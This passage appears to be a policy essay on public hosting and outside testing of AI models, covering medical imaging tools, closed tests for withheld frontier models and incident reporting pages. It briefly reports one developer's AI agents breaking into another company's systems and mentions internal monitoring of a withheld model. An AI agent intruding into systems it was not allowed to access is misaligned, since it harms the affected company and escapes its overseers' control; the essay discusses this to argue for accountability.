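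Access should go mainly to registered clinicians and researchers who bring their own scans. The website could ask for the confirmed diagnosis before showing the model's answer. That would discourage patients from using the site as a free doctor, and it would provide the information needed to check any disagreement between the diagnosis and the model's answer. Medical image files often contain the patient's name, so the software should remove it before the file leaves the tester's computer. Patients without a confirmed diagnosis could still use the reporting page.

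For a large city hospital, an audit by radiologists would probably work as well as public hosting, with less risk to private data. But auditors can test only the scans they have. A rural hospital with an unusual scanner could use the hosted version to test the model on a hundred of its own past cases before buying it. This benefit is narrower than the proposal promises. A hospital could also get it by asking for a trial in its contract, so requiring public hosting would mainly help hospitals too small to bargain for one.

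### A rule for the withheld general model

Here, while the model is withheld, the law should require a closed test instead of public hosting. The developer should not be able to dismiss the examiners, and if they find it safe, vetted users should then get access in stages. Once the developer releases the model commercially, the lighter rules for products already on sale would apply. Until then, an outside body should review the exemption from public hosting every three months, because a dangerous model may become ordinary within six months.

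This leaves the system that could do the most damage with the least public scrutiny. Developers can also keep using a model they withhold from the public. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, but did not stop using it. A developer might even prefer to stay exempt and sell the model only to a few hundred favoured customers.

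The law could make that less attractive by requiring developers to reserve a share of places for independent testers once a set number of outside organisations have access. It should also require a reporting page from the day the developer starts using the model, even if nobody outside can query the model. When one developer's agents break into another company's systems, as happened to Hugging Face, that company needs to reach someone who can stop the agents, and a hosted version of the model doesn't help with that.
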